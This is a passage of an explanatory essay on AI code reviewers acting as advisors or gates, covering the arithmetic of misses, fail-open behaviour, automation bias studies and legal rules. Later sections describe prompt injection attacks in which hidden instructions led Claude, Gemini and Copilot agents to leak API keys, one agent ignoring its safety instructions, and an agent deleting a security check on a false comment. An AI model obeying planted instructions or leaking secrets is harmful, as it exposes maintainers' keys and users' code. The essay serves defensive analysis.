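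Multiplying the averages gives the wrong result because the reviewer and the person tend to fail on the same changes. Strigini and colleagues correct for this by adding a covariance term to their formula. The term is positive when the cases the machine tends to miss are also the ones where its misses most mislead the person. It can be negative if the machine is good at what people are bad at, and such a machine could be very useful even if its average were mediocre.

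An attacker who knows about the two kinds will send only subtle changes. The chance of success is then 0.36, three times the estimate based on the averages. The attacker has used no false description or hidden instruction, and the reviewer hasn't become worse. Only the mix of submissions has changed, which Strigini and colleagues call the "demand profile".

In a numerical example with realistic but invented values, 90% of cancers are easy to spot and 10% are difficult. A specialist working with a detection aid misses 14.3% of the easy ones and 60.5% of the difficult ones, or 18.9% overall. The designers can make the aid ten times less likely to miss a cancer, but only for one of the two groups. The specialist's overall miss rate falls to 18.7% if they choose the easy cancers and to 17.1% if they choose the difficult ones.

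Neither improvement looks impressive in cancer detection, because nobody selects the cancers for difficulty. An attacker would choose difficult cases. If every case is difficult, the first improvement doesn't help, and the second lowers the miss rate from 60.5% to 42.1%. A vendor that tunes its reviewer to raise average performance could easily pick the first.

Averages can also hide the harm an aid does when it helps with some cases and hinders with others. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) warn in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* that common ways of assessing computer aids may miss such effects.

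For security, the relevant m is the highest miss rate among all the changes that would serve the attacker's purpose. Nobody can measure that directly because the possible changes are endless, but miss rates for each type of flaw come closer than one overall rate. For a project exposed to the login flaw that four of Thornton's five commercial models missed, the m = 1 column may be a better guide than the m = 0.2 column. An attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need to know in advance which flaw to use.

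### False rejects as an attack

So far the arithmetic has covered only harmful changes, and by that measure the strictest arrangement looks best. But it also blocks contributors whose changes are harmless. Suppose the reviewer flags 5% of harmless pull requests, and people reject 30% of those and accept all the other harmless ones. If the reviewer only comments, or if its approval is sufficient but not necessary, the project rejects 1.5% of harmless changes. If the reviewer is the sole gate, or if the project requires both its approval and a person's, the project rejects the full 5%.

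Sah and Stiglitz also found that requiring both approvals, rather than either one, rejects more good projects but lets in fewer bad ones. They concluded that a second approval is worth more when bad projects are common relative to good ones and when the losses from bad projects are large compared with the gains from good ones.

In a thousand pull requests, one of them harmful, changing the reviewer from a commenter to a required approver would prevent 0.16 harmful merges on average (0.28 minus 0.12) and block 35 more harmless changes. That is about 220 harmless changes blocked for each harmful merge prevented. This may be acceptable for a library that protects people's passwords, particularly if a maintainer can sort out most of the blocked changes in a few minutes, but it probably isn't for a hobby project. If an attacker has raised m to 1, requiring the reviewer's approval prevents no more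 harmful merges than letting it comment, but still blocks 35 more harmless changes.

An attacker can also cause false rejects on purpose. The simplest target is one honest pull request, such as the one that would restore the file library's missing path check. If the attacker gets the reviewer to flag the repair, a required approver or a sole gate will block it. A reviewer that only comments will post a bogus finding, which the maintainer may or may not believe. With the values above, the false flag would delay the repair 30% of the time when the reviewer comments and every time when it decides.

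For the library's users, rejecting the repair has the same effect as approving the original deletion, for as long as the rejection stands. It also hurts the contributor. A volunteer whose first contribution draws an accusation of sabotage, of the kind Opus 4.7 made in SEVRA-Bench, may not come back.

A second kind of attack targets the people who read the findings. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, lists it as *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data*. Attackers feed a system material that triggers many detections, so that analysts waste time reviewing them. The entry also covers flooding an AI agent with minor events that need a person's decision. It defines the technique but gives no measurements of it, and none of the studies of code reviewers tested it.

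In code review, an attacker could submit a large change full of small, genuine faults. The reviewer would flag each one correctly and so score well on a test of accuracy. But a maintainer with forty comments to read has less attention for the one that matters, so hf, the chance of letting the harm through despite a flag, goes up.

Some ways of reducing noise help the attacker. A team can limit the number of minor findings in each Claude Code Review report, which does little harm as long as the serious ones still appear. It can also write rules telling the reviewer to post no findings for certain files or branches. Anthropic suggests generated code, copied third-party libraries and machine-written branches as common candidates. Skipping these is a sensible way to save time, but m is 1 for anything the reviewer skips. If a flood of false alarms from one folder persuades a team to exclude it,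 the attacker has used false rejects to get false accepts.

Raising the threshold for reporting has a similar effect. At the low and medium effort settings, Anthropic's local review command reports only its most confident findings, which leads to fewer false positives, according to its documentation. It presumably also misses more real problems. Strigini and colleagues describe the same tradeoff in cancer-detection programs, whose designers can often greatly reduce misses by accepting more false alarms.

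### When people stop listening

The last kind of attack works more slowly, by eroding trust in the reviewer. MITRE's *Erode AI Model Integrity* defines it as degrading a system's performance with hostile inputs until the organisation loses confidence in it. The organisation then wastes time and money repairing the system and doing its work by hand.

A reviewer can lose people's confidence without an attacker. In the example of a thousand pull requests, the reviewer raises about 50 false alarms, and has an 80% chance of flagging the single harmful change. Only about one flag in 63 is then a warning of an attack. (Many of the others may be useful reports of ordinary bugs, which would keep people reading.)

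Separating two habits helps show what happens when people stop listening. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler) defines compliance as the tendency to act when there is an alert and reliance as the tendency not to act when there is none. In the arithmetic, compliance makes hf lower than h0, and reliance makes hs higher than h0.

Suppose false alarms destroy compliance but don't affect reliance. People ignore the flags, so hf rises from 0.2 to 0.5, but they still find silence reassuring, so hs stays at 0.6. With m at 0.2, the comment-only figure becomes 0.12 + 0.40 = 0.52. The reviewer is as good at finding flaws as before, but the project is slightly worse off than with no reviewer. The break-even point is an hf of 0.475, so the commenter does net harm only if compliance disappears almost completely.

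People who ignore a reviewer's warnings would probably also stop trusting its silence. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) ask whether false alarms are worse than misses. They later reported that false alarms reduced both compliance (heeding warnings) and reliance (trusting silence), while misses reduced only reliance. If people come to ignore the reviewer entirely, hs and hf both return to h0 and the figure is 0.50. The project is then still paying for a reviewer that no longer helps it.

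This attack doesn't directly affect a required approver, because hf doesn't appear in m·hs. A flag stops the change whether or not people believe it. But maintainers who keep getting false alarms will look for a way around them, most likely by adding an override that people use without reading the flag, or by dropping the requirement. Either one makes hf matter again, after people have learned to ignore the flags.

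### When no verdict arrives

Sometimes the reviewer crashes, runs out of time or money, or returns text that the rest of the system can't read. The pipeline then has to handle the pull request without a usable answer. Engineers say that a system fails open if it lets things through when a component breaks, and fails closed if it stops them.

With the same invented human values, a missing review has these effects on the chance that a harmful change passes:

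| Arrangement | If a missing review counts as approval | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Comment-only | 0.50 if the person notices that there was no review, 0.60 if they think it found nothing | The same, since a comment never counts as approval |
| Sole gate | 1 | 0 |
| Required in addition to a person | 0.50 or 0.60, as above | 0 |
| Either approval suffices | 1 | 0.50 or 0.60, as above |

The zeros also apply to honest changes. If the reviewer is the only gate and it fails closed, an outage stops all work until somebody repairs or bypasses it. An attacker who can cause the outage can therefore block every contributor at once.

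Anthropic documents that Claude Code Review fails open. When the service hits an internal error or its time limit, the title of the pull request's check mentions the error or timeout, but the check's conclusion is still "neutral", so the merge can go ahead. The service posts no findings and doesn't try again. After an organisation reaches its spending cap, merges can also go ahead without review until the next billing period starts or an administrator raises the cap.

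This design is reasonable for a comment-only reviewer. A failed review removes the comments and leaves the person's decision at h0, provided that the person notices the failure. They may not notice, because a successful review that finds nothing also leaves a neutral check and no findings. The check's title is different, and the service may add a short confirmation, but a maintainer who only looks for complaints will see none in either case. The failed review then has the same effect as a fully misled one, 0.60, without the attacker having to mislead the reviewer.

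Someone also has to trigger another review, and GitHub's "Re-run" button doesn't do it. Either a person with at least collaborator access requests the review in a comment, or the author pushes a new commit, which works only if the service is set to review every push. If it is set to run one review when the pull request opens, later commits get no review unless somebody asks, so a clean result may describe an older version of the code. Because reviews take 20 minutes on average, an impatient maintainer can also merge before the findings arrive.

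The same behaviour is dangerous if a team treats the reviewer as a gate. An administrator might require the Claude check to pass before a merge, believing that the reviewer now has to approve. But GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* explains that a neutral conclusion counts as successful, so the check would pass even after a timeout or a review with ten serious findings. According to GitHub's *Status checks*, a "timed out" conclusion usually means that someone must look into the check before the merge, but Claude Code Review puts the timeout in the title and leaves the conclusion neutral.

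A team that uses its own script to block merges based on the reviewer's findings also needs a rule for reviews that fail and return no findings. If the script treats a missing count as zero, it approves every change whenever the review service is down. When the script is the only gate, this raises the chance of harm from m to 1. If the project also requires a person's approval, that person becomes the only check and may not know that the review failed.

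When approval from either the model or a person is enough, a failed review does much less harm than a wrong approval. Claude Code Review never approves a pull request, so a failed review leaves the decision with a person unless the team's own script turns "no serious findings" into an approval.

Even a careful team can overlook how GitHub treats skipped work. If a filter on file paths or a commit message causes GitHub to skip an entire workflow (a set of automated jobs), its checks stay pending, and a required one blocks the merge. If GitHub skips only one job because a condition isn't met, GitHub reports that job as successful. GitHub also skips a job when another job it depends on fails, and warns that the skipped job may not block the merge. If a team puts the review in one job and the decision to block in a second job that depends on it, a crash in the review causes GitHub to skip the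 second job, and the pull request may go through. GitHub documents a setting that makes the second job run even when the first fails.

The meaning of a neutral result can also change later in the pipeline. Render, a company that hosts web applications, lets customers deploy new code automatically once its checks have passed. Until June 2025, only "success" counted as a pass. Render's *"Neutral" and "Skipped" GitHub checks no longer block auto-deploys* (2025) announced that neutral and skipped checks would count too. This helped customers whose comment-only reviewer always ends as neutral, because such a reviewer would previously have blocked every automatic deployment. It also means that a timeout in such a reviewer no longer blocks deployment.

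An attacker may be able to cause a failure on purpose by using up a spending cap. A very large change might also cause one, since reviews cost more as the change grows and the service has a time limit, though nobody has published a test of this against Claude Code Review. Planted comments might work too, given the garbled answers in Cloudflare's experiments.

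## When does a comment become a decision in practice?

A comment can gain authority when somebody connects it to a merge rule or to a program that acts on it, or when people get into the habit of doing what it recommends. A new merge rule is visible in a settings page or a script, but a team can form a habit without anybody choosing or recording it, so the evidence on habits comes mostly from experiments on people.

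### Settings that give a comment force

Claude Code Review's check always ends as "neutral", but each review also publishes a machine-readable count of its findings by severity. "Important" findings are bugs that the author should fix before merging, "nits" are minor, and a third category covers bugs that were already in the code. Anthropic documents how to fetch the counts and suggests them to teams that want to gate merges. If a team writes a short script that fails whenever the important count is above zero, and requires the script to pass before merging, the reviewer's findings can block a merge.

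The gate then depends on what "important" means, and a team can redefine that in REVIEW.md. Anthropic encourages teams to do so, because a prototype doesn't need the same standards as a production service. A narrow definition gives some findings a yellow marker instead of a red one, which affects only the comments until a script starts counting the red markers. The definition then determines which changes pass. Suppose the file library's team had written that only crashes and lost data are important. The reviewer could notice the missing path check, describe it accurately and label it a nit, and the script would let the change pass. The team may have written that definition months before anyone thought of adding a script.

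Before September 2026, Copilot always left a "Comment" review, which neither counted toward a merge nor blocked one, according to the earlier version of GitHub's *copilot code review* documentation. Since September 1, its approval can count toward a merge if an administrator allows it. Administrators of an organisation can turn approvals on for every repository at once, so the maintainers of a particular project may not have made the choice themselves. Copilot's approval lapses if the author pushes new commits, so an attacker can't get a harmless version approved and then add the harmful part.

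The assessment that comes with every Copilot review has no formal weight, but it may still influence maintainers a lot. A maintainer given only a list of findings still has to decide whether the change is good enough, whereas "Ready to approve" answers that question in the overview comment, where a busy person looks first. Nobody seems to have published how often maintainers go against the assessment.

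GitLab, which runs a similar code-hosting service, has stricter written rules. GitLab's *Automated MR Security Reviewer* describes a trial of an AI reviewer that looks for security flaws in merge requests (GitLab's term for pull requests). A human must validate every finding, and staff must not merge, block or escalate based on the reviewer's output alone. However, these limits apply "during this phase", and the trial is meant to test whether the reviewer can work reliably without a human in the loop.

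The trial also gave the reviewer some authority by accident. When the reviewer starts, it posts a comment that opens a discussion thread. GitLab won't merge a change while any thread is open, and the reviewer can't close its own. It therefore blocks every merge request it looks at, clean or not, until somebody closes the thread by hand. This is mostly a nuisance, but it also gets people used to closing the security reviewer's threads as a routine step before merging.

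Readers can give even a written record more weight than anyone intended. In May 2026, Linux kernel developers argued over whether a commit should record that an AI tool had analysed it. Krzysztof Kozlowski called such records clutter that would mean nothing to him a year later. Gushchin (2026), in *Re: Stop false review statements*, replied that the tool was open source. A reader less experienced than Kozlowski could easily think the record meant that someone had vouched for the change.

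### Agents that act on comments

A comment can also change the code before any maintainer has agreed with it. In its training material, Anthropic teaches a workflow in which Claude usually waits for someone to tag it on a review comment. For pull requests that Claude opened itself, Anthropic suggests that teams write a command that collects all the unresolved comments and failing checks, fixes them, pushes the result, and repeats until only a code owner's approval is missing, without anyone choosing which comments deserve a response. Anthropic also recommends tracking the share of comments resolved "without a human touching the branch" as a sign of success.

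Suppose Claude opens a pull request that restores the file library's path check, and an automated reviewer comments that the check is redundant because it relied on a false statement in the project's documentation. The reviewer can only comment, but Claude reads the comment, deletes the check, and marks the comment as resolved. When the code owner looks at the pull request, it has no open comments. The diff doesn't show the check either, because it shows only the net change, and Claude added the lines and then removed them. The code owner can still reject the pull request, but they would have to notice that the check is missing.

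Outsiders can usually comment on a public project, so a command that doesn't check who wrote each comment would treat a stranger's comment the same as a maintainer's.

The code owner in this example is often the only person involved. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports that Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou sorted 25,264 pull requests written by coding agents between May and July 2025. In 78.9% of them, a single developer did both the reviewing and the fixing. These pull requests merged about as often as those with several people (81.2% and 80.3%), but merge rates don't measure how many contained mistakes. In many of these cases, the developer had presumably also asked for the change and would tend to want it finished.

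### Ten levels of automation

Engineers have long had terms for the difference between advising and deciding. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four jobs that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Each can be automated to a different degree. The paper uses a scale from 1 to 10 for choosing and doing, and six of its levels have clear counterparts in code review.

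| Level | What the computer does | A counterpart in code review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | A person reviews alone |
| 4 | Suggests one course of action | Copilot's assessment that a change is ready to approve |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person agrees | An agent offers a fix and applies it once the author accepts |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto | A change merges after a day unless someone objects |
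| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Copilot's approval satisfies the merge rule and the change merges automatically |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | A pipeline merges and deploys whatever the reviewer passes, with nobody watching |

The same model, reading the same pull request, can operate at level 4 or level 7 depending on a setting. The four jobs help explain why people underestimate this change. A reviewer that reads the whole repository and analyses every line already does most of the gathering and analysis, so letting it choose as well can look like a small step.

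The scale records who is allowed to act, but not whether the person at level 4 thinks before agreeing. If a maintainer approves everything that Copilot marks as ready, the project gets the same results as it would at level 7, with one extra click. Parasuraman and colleagues listed complacency among the human problems that designers should weigh when they choose a level.

### What people do with wrong advice

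*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains two kinds of mistake found in this research. People make errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the aid didn't flag. An attacker who wants a harmful change merged can benefit from either. If the model reviewing the change finds nothing, people may miss the problem too, and if it also calls the change ready to approve, they may follow that bad advice.

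The most useful experiments with language models come from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. This group's accuracy averaged 73.3%, against 84.9% for the doctors who received sound advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Training evidently didn't fully protect the doctors from bad advice. But the trial compared wrong advice with right advice, so it doesn't show how accurate the doctors would have been without any.

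Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, come closer to that. They asked 46 dermatology doctors 16 questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its cited sources and could change their own. Overall, the model raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 of the 736 decisions, the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong, and in 17 of those (35%) the doctor gave up the correct answer.

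Doctors kept their own correct answer only 8 times out of 23 when they judged that at least one source supported the model's wrong answer, compared with 23 times out of 25 when they saw no support. These groups are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign citations at random, so the wrong answers that seemed to have support may also just have been more plausible. Even so, the doctors examined the evidence and were misled by it, which, as the researchers point out, isn't blind obedience. Models that review code also cite evidence, such as file names and line numbers, so people could find it hard to reject a misled model's comment when it points to a real line of code.

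The doctors had also committed to an answer before they saw the model's. Research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* suggests that asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance, so the rate may be higher than 35% for a maintainer who opens a pull request and finds the automated review already at the top.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include the many assessments in which the advice was right or the pathologist was wrong to begin with. By the same measure, the figure for Chanda's doctors is 17 in 736, or about 2%. These low figures are the relevant ones for ordinary use, where the aid is usually right, but the 35% is the relevant figure for an attack, because the attacker makes sure that the aid is wrong.

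People can be much less accurate when an AI's suggestion is wrong. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The system was simulated, and it suggested only a category, without any reasoning. But a maintainer would see a similar sequence, with a run of good reviews followed by one that an attacker has corrupted.

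People may also accept a comment because checking it takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. Finding out whether a path check is redundant can mean reading several files and perhaps running the program, while accepting the reviewer's claim takes a second.

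*What's the Difference?* (2026) reports that when an AI's estimate matched a pathologist's own mistaken estimate, it entrenched the mistake, an effect the paper calls "false confirmation". Similarly, an automated reviewer that repeats the author's false explanation could strengthen the belief of a maintainer who already half believes it.

### Developers given an automated review

Most writing on automation bias in code review borrows from studies like these. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) acknowledges that its evidence comes from pathology. The one controlled experiment on code review itself is *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024). It is old for this field, since its automated reviews came from GPT-4, but *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) still relied on it as its evidence against over-trust.

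The researchers planted 48 problems, ranging from poor documentation to faulty logic, in 12 short programs and asked 29 developers to review the programs. Some reviews started from scratch. Others started from a review by GPT-4, which the developer could edit, add to or throw away. A third set started from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had written it themselves but told the developers that it was automated. There were 24 reviews of each kind.

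The GPT-4 reviews covered 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers who started from these reviews found a median of 50%, the same as developers who had no help. They reported more problems in total, but the extra ones were mostly minor. They saved no time and felt no more confident.

Developers who started from the complete list kept nearly everything on it, but they checked each item against the code, so they took about as long as those who worked alone. They tended to neglect code that the comments didn't mention. Across all the reviews, the unaided developers commented on 484 different lines, while those with GPT-4's help commented on only 371, mostly ones GPT-4 had already flagged.

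A rough calculation suggests how strong this effect might be. If the developers kept all of the 42% that GPT-4 had listed, they found only about 8 of the 58 percentage points it had not listed, or 14%. If they kept 89%, the average for all of GPT-4's comments, they found about 22% of what it had not listed. Developers without help found half of everything. In the earlier notation, *hs* would be roughly 0.8 or higher when *h0* is 0.5, considerably worse than the 0.6 in the invented example.

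That estimate is probably too pessimistic. It mixes averages with medians, and GPT-4 is likely to have missed the harder problems, which unaided developers would also miss more often. A fair comparison would measure how often unaided developers found the problems that GPT-4 missed. The planted problems also mostly concerned quality rather than security. For example, GPT-4 missed a converter that used base 8 for hexadecimal numbers, which is a serious bug, but nobody had tried to hide it.

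Working developers describe the same risk. One respondent in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) worried that colleagues would assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it." In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of the developers surveyed often worried that relying on AI would make reviews shallower. They offered ways of coping with the other severe problems they reported, such as inaccurate comments, but none for this one. In the same survey, 45% frequently saw AI comments that the code's author hadn't responded to. Developers can evidently ignore an AI reviewer's comments and still feel reassured when it doesn't flag a problem.

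No published experiment appears to have given developers a review from a model that an attacker had misled, then recorded whether they approved the change. For now, the medical trials and Tufano's study are the best available guide, and their results support the same conclusion.

### How much human review is left

Calling a reviewer "advisory" assumes that somebody will consider its advice, but one widely repeated figure suggests that often nobody does. In a survey covering 6,480 pull requests from 300 active repositories (about 22 per repository), 73% of merged pull requests reached the main branch without substantive review by a person or a bot. ThreatCluster's *AI Code Reviewers Exploited by Image-Based Prompt Injection Attacks*, a news summary, traces the figure to the website of ASSET, a security research group, where it appeared in July 2026.

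The figure comes from the group's own website, and it circulated with news of an attack on AI reviewers that depends on people not looking at the changes. It could still be correct, but it depends heavily on what counts as "substantive". Someone who reads a change carefully and clicks "approve" without writing anything may leave the same record as someone who doesn't read it.

A larger dataset shows a similar pattern. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) analysed 77,949 merged pull requests in 261 repositories. About a third of those in team repositories merged with no approval, and 62% of all approvals contained no words. If each approved pull request had exactly one approval, these figures would mean that about 75% had either no approval or a silent one, close to the earlier 73%. Reviewsaur sells a tool that quizzes reviewers on what they have read, so it has a commercial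 interest in reporting poor reviews. The 509 approvals that arrived faster than anyone could have read the change need less interpretation.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source repositories for AI research and development, a person other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. This finding and the previous two can all be true, despite seeming to conflict, because a silent approval counts as a formal review. In the same repositories, human comments per thousand lines had fallen by June 2026 to 46% of their early 2024 level on pull requests without AI and to 36% on those with it. Some of that drop may come from larger pull requests rather than less careful reviewing. In Reviewsaur's data, the typical pull request grew from 85 lines in 2022 to 124 in 2026. If people had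 kept writing the same number of comments on each, that growth alone would have cut the rate per line by almost a third.

None of this shows how closely maintainers read a stranger's first contribution. Many of the unreviewed changes probably come from trusted people merging their own work, and some companies skip review on purpose, as Vercel's *58 percent of prs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes. An outsider may well get more scrutiny than an attacker who has taken over a trusted contributor's account, whose changes may be reviewed only by the automated comment.

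### Manuscripts and job applications

In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei found 17 unpublished academic papers, from 14 institutions, that contained hidden instructions telling AI peer reviewers to be positive. The instructions were in white text or tiny print so that people wouldn't see them. ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, declared that planting such text to get a favourable review was misconduct. It had also forbidden its reviewers to use language models, so the text could have helped an author only if a reviewer broke that rule.

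For its 2026 conference, ICML hid its own instructions in the manuscripts it sent to reviewers, meant to make a language model include certain phrases in its review. It then rejected nearly 500 papers by reviewers who had promised not to use a language model but submitted reviews containing the phrases. These reviews were presented as the judgements of human experts, but a model had written at least part of each one, and the reviewer had passed it on without noticing the phrases. The episode also shows that hidden instructions can work on the tools reviewers use. It doesn't show how often they work, because this method couldn't detect a model that ignored them.

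Other conferences have officially adopted AI reviews. AAAI gave each paper in the main track of its 2026 conference one clearly labelled AI review. These reviews carried no scores and no recommendation to accept or reject, and people made the decisions. GitHub, by contrast, puts an assessment in every Copilot review. Without a score to average in, a committee member has to read the text to get anything from the review. Readers can still rely on a review without fully checking it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a scientist assessing AI-written reviews thought that a criticism of a paper's code seemed correct, but admitted to not having read all of the code.

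When reviewers use AI privately and give scores themselves, the scores seem to shift. *The AI Review Lottery* (Latona and colleagues, 2024) estimated that at least 15.8% of the reviews for another conference, ICLR 2024, were written with AI assistance. These reviews tended to give higher scores, and borderline papers that received an AI-assisted review were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted than comparable papers that didn't. The study matched similar papers rather than assigning reviews at random, so part of the gap may have another cause.

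In hiring, the advice is often a ranking. Suppose 500 people apply for a job and a recruiter reads the top 20 applications. Formally, the software has made no decision. But however carefully the recruiter judges those 20, the other 480 applicants are rejected without a human decision. An applicant who uses hidden text to get into the top 20 also pushes someone else out. Whether a ranking acts as a gate therefore depends on how far down the list people read, which isn't a setting in the software.

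Recruiters who read the applications themselves can still follow an AI's recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose between equally qualified candidates of different races, with recommendations from a simulated AI. Participants chose the groups at equal rates when they had no recommendations or unbiased ones. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured the same group in up to 90% of cases. They weren't professional recruiters with a career at stake, but they had no reason to prefer that group except the advice.

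Companies that sell software for screening job candidates usually maintain that the employer decides. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US lawsuit over alleged discrimination by such software, a federal judge declined in 2024 to dismiss the case on that ground. If the software recommends some candidates and rejects others, as the complaint alleged, its maker may be acting as the employer's agent. The court has not yet established what the software did.

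### When a score is legally a decision

European law has a more developed answer, which began with the case of a woman in Germany who couldn't get a loan. The lender had received a poor score for her from SCHUFA, a credit agency that estimates how likely people are to pay their debts. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA gave her some general information but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions.

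Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions made with the person's explicit consent. In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the EU Court of Justice rejected an argument from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that would have put its scores outside the article. The court held that producing a score is an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. The court that referred the case had noted that banks refuse a consumer loan in almost every case when the applicant's score is low.

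The Court's main reason was practical. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation, and the bank doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. SCHUFA does know, but it would have no duty to explain, so the applicant might not get an explanation from either company.

On this approach, an output's authority depends on what people do with it, not on what its maker calls it. This resembles the importance index in Strigini's formula, which measures how much the final decision depends on the machine's output, although the Court gave no number for "strongly". A hiring score that recruiters follow almost every time could plausibly fall under the same rule. Most automated code reviews wouldn't, because Article 22 protects people from decisions about themselves, and a code review is not about the people harmed by a vulnerable file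 library.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. The makers of such a system must supply it in a way that lets overseers understand its limits, override or disregard its output, and stop it. They must also help overseers stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls "automation bias", particularly when the system makes recommendations for people to act on. But awareness may not prevent over-reliance. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had been trained in the use of AI and were still less accurate when its advice was wrong.

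Software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Article 14 was due to apply to it from August 2026. A law that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for the uses on that list, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, so for now a rejected applicant in the EU has to rely on that article and the SCHUFA judgment.

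The Act also exempts some systems on its list if they don't "materially influence" the outcome of a decision, for instance because they only do preparatory work. A vendor probably couldn't claim this for software that merely sorts applications for a human to read, because the exemption never covers systems that profile people, and scoring applicants on their personal data normally counts as profiling. Code review and academic peer review aren't on the list, so the Act doesn't require a software project or a conference to find out whether its human reviewers ever disagree with the machine.

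## What can a reviewer with read-only access leak or set off?

A reviewer can also do damage without anyone acting on its verdict. Suppose the file library's reviewer runs in an automated workflow on GitHub. The workflow holds an API key, which is a password for a paid service, to call the language model, and a token to post comments. A stranger opens a pull request with a hidden instruction in the description, and the reviewer copies the API key into its comment. The maintainer closes the pull request without merging it, so no file changes, but the stranger has the key and can spend the project's money.

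### Three capabilities that are dangerous together

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, named this problem the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker plants an instruction in the untrusted content that makes the system find the private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

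Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" turns the idea into a design rule. As Microsoft restates it, an AI workflow should never combine untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or secrets, and the ability to change state or communicate externally. The rule is a little broader than Willison's version because it also covers an agent that deletes something or starts a deployment without sending data out.

A reviewer has to read untrusted input. It also can't easily do without an outward channel, because anyone can read its comments in a public repository. The remaining option is to limit its access to private data. In a public project the code isn't secret, so the private data is mostly keys and tokens. The program that calls the model needs the API key, but the model doesn't. Private projects are harder because the code is itself private data. Fewer people can read the comments there, but they may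 include a contractor whom the company wants to keep out of its other projects.

A reviewer that is forbidden to comment can still leak data if it can open web pages, because opening a page sends a request to whoever runs the site. Willison (2026) reports an attack on Claude's page-reading tool, which restricted the addresses it would open. The attackers built a site with links for the letters of the alphabet, and the order in which Claude followed them spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed this by stopping the tool from following links found in pages it had fetched. *The Summer of Johann*, also by Willison, lists an earlier case in which a coding agent could leak access tokens by putting them in the address of an image.

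Neither rule covers wrong verdicts. A gate with no access to secrets or sensitive systems satisfies the Rule of Two, but someone who misleads it can still get the path check deleted.

### Comment and Control

In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, published an attack that he called "Comment and Control". It worked on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub Copilot Agent, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. The name plays on "command and control", the term for the servers that attackers normally use to direct hijacked machines. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* explains that this attack used GitHub itself instead, placing instructions in pull request titles, issues and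 comments. A firewall that blocks unfamiliar addresses does little to stop this, because the agent needs access to GitHub to do its work.

Claude Code Security Review looks for security flaws in pull requests. It could also run commands on the machine that held the workflow's keys, and Guan got it to reveal them, according to his own account, which ThreatCluster reproduces. Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity, paid him $100, and said that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". It then added security advice to the documentation and blocked one command, which lists running programs. Blocking it closed one route to the keys, which remained on the machine.

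The Gemini agent works on GitHub issues. The researchers added a passage that imitated a section of trusted content, and the agent ignored its safety instructions and published its own API key in the repository's issues. Google paid $1,337, according to a report from The Register that ThreatCluster reproduces. The agent's behavior fits Ye and colleagues' finding that wording can outweigh labels.

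Copilot Agent was better protected, but Guan still got past its protections. GitHub had filtered the secrets out of the agent's environment, scanned its output for anything that looked like a key, and put the agent behind a firewall.

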